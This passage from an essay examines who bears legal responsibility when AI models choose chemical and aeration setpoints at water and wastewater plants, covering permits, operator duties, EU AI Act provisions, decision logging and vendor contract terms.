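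A model can't hold a certificate, so a certified person has to remain in charge, but it is less clear what that person must do. If an operator sets the model's limits at the start of a 12-hour shift and the model then chooses 72 setpoints, the operator may not have made those decisions in any meaningful sense. A state could settle this by requiring a certified operator to approve the limits, the fallback thresholds and each new model version.

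Water-quality rules apply no matter how a plant sets its chemical doses. For filtered surface water, federal rules prohibit the disinfectant level entering the network from staying below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. Idaho's rules, as published by Justia, also require conventional filtration plants to add coagulant whenever they operate, so a model there couldn't save chemicals by stopping the coagulant when the river runs clear.

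Under the federal Clean Water Act, the holder of a wastewater discharge permit is liable for exceeding its limits even if it wasn't careless. Permits allow a defence for an "upset", a temporary breach caused by something beyond the holder's reasonable control. This defence excludes operational error and poorly designed treatment, and it covers only limits based on treatment technology, whereas ammonia limits are often set to protect the river's water quality. A utility that connected a model to its blowers would therefore struggle to avoid liability by blaming the model.

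### Dividing responsibility

A regulator will usually turn to the utility first. The utility can use contracts to recover its costs from a supplier, but not to transfer its permit duties. The table gives a reasonable division of responsibility for the aeration example, based on what each party can control.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Permissions, maintenance, staffing and the decision to use the model | Effluent quality, clean sensors, a working fallback and enough trained staff |
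| Licensed operator | Decisions during the shift | Reasonable action on the information and authority available |
| Integrator | Connections between the model, SCADA and the PLC | Correct units and timestamps, command limits and the switch to fallback |
| Equipment supplier | Analysers, PLCs and blowers | Performance to specification, security fixes and disclosure of any built-in AI |
| Model vendor | Training, model versions and updates | Performance in the stated conditions and prompt notice of known faults |

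The operator has the least bargaining power. If a procedure makes the operator responsible for "all model outputs", the operator can be blamed for setpoints that no one could have checked in the time available. An operator who ignores a clear alarm is more at fault than one whose screen showed ammonium on target because the analyser read too low.

A utility can also take on the vendor's role without intending to. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that turns an ordinary AI product into a high-risk system can become its legal provider, for example by using a general forecasting model to set chlorine doses. The original vendor must then share documentation and known failure modes and provide access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A utility should look for that clause before it buys.

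### Finding the cause of a wrong command

Suppose ammonium passes 3 mg/L overnight and the PLC's record shows an oxygen setpoint of 0.8 mg/L. To find out why, investigators need records from every step.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the analyser report? | Raw reading, sampling time, quality flag and last calibration |
| What did the model receive? | Exact inputs after unit conversion and gap filling |
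| Which model made the decision? | Version of the weights, settings and input software |
| What did the PLC do with the command? | Requested setpoint, applied setpoint, rejected commands and controller state |
| What could the operator see and do? | Displayed values, alarms, acknowledgements and approvals |
| Did anyone change the system? | Remote sessions, updates and changes to the PLC program |

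With these records, engineers can rerun the stored model version on the stored inputs. If it now gives 1.9 mg/L, something altered the command after the inference, perhaps the integrator's software or an intruder. If it gives 0.8 mg/L again and the inputs were accurate, the fault is probably in the model. The vendor would then be responsible, unless the plant was operating outside the vendor's stated conditions.

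If a laboratory sample shows that the analyser read 1 mg/L too low, the cause may be missed cleaning or an instrument that drifted faster than its specification allows. The PLC may also have applied the setpoint after it expired, which would be a programming fault. Several of these faults can occur together, so a contract that assumes only one party is responsible will probably lead to a dispute.

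Rerunning a language model is less conclusive because, as CISA notes, developers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce a different answer. The log therefore has to contain the complete input and the original output, since it may be impossible to recreate them later.

If each decision takes 10 kB, logging 144 decisions a day requires about 0.5 GB a year, so storage is no obstacle. The utility should hold its own copy of the logs so that a vendor doesn't control the only evidence in a dispute. It should also keep them for longer than the EU's six-month minimum, because a fault in the training data may not appear until another season.

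CISA's list of vendor terms is a good starting point for the contract. It includes full details of AI features, where the models run, how the vendor may use plant data, and the operator's right to disable AI functions. A utility also needs terms that CISA leaves out or only touches on:

- the operating conditions in which the vendor stands behind the model
- a deadline for reporting a known fault, such as 24 hours
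- no update without the utility's approval
- access to old model versions for as long as the utility keeps the logs
- a duty to help investigate incidents, and a stated share of the costs

### Whether water models need their own rules

The case for relying on existing duties is that they regulate results. Too little chlorine is dangerous whether a person, a PLC or a model chose the dose, and the utility is liable in each case. Rules for unattended plants already require override, alarms and standby staff. AI-specific rules add disputes about definitions, as with the chlorine controller, and small utilities have few people to handle them. Better enforcement might also do more good than new rules, as regular tests of the backup batteries and valves might have at Richmond.

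Supporters of specific rules can reply that duties about results often take effect only after harm has occurred. The plant's online record may also look compliant because it comes from the same faulty analyser that gave the model bad readings. A vendor's update can change how a controller behaves without changing how the equipment looks. A small utility may lack the bargaining power to get logs or fault notices from a large supplier, whereas a law could require all suppliers to provide them.

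The stronger case is for adding a few specific rules to the existing duties. Regulators could require logs detailed enough to rerun a decision, prompt notice of known faults, approval of each model version by a certified operator, and a tested fallback. Putting these requirements in permits and in the rules for unattended plants would also cover wastewater, which the EU's high-risk category largely leaves out. Lighter requirements would be enough for a leak alert that only sends out a repair crew.
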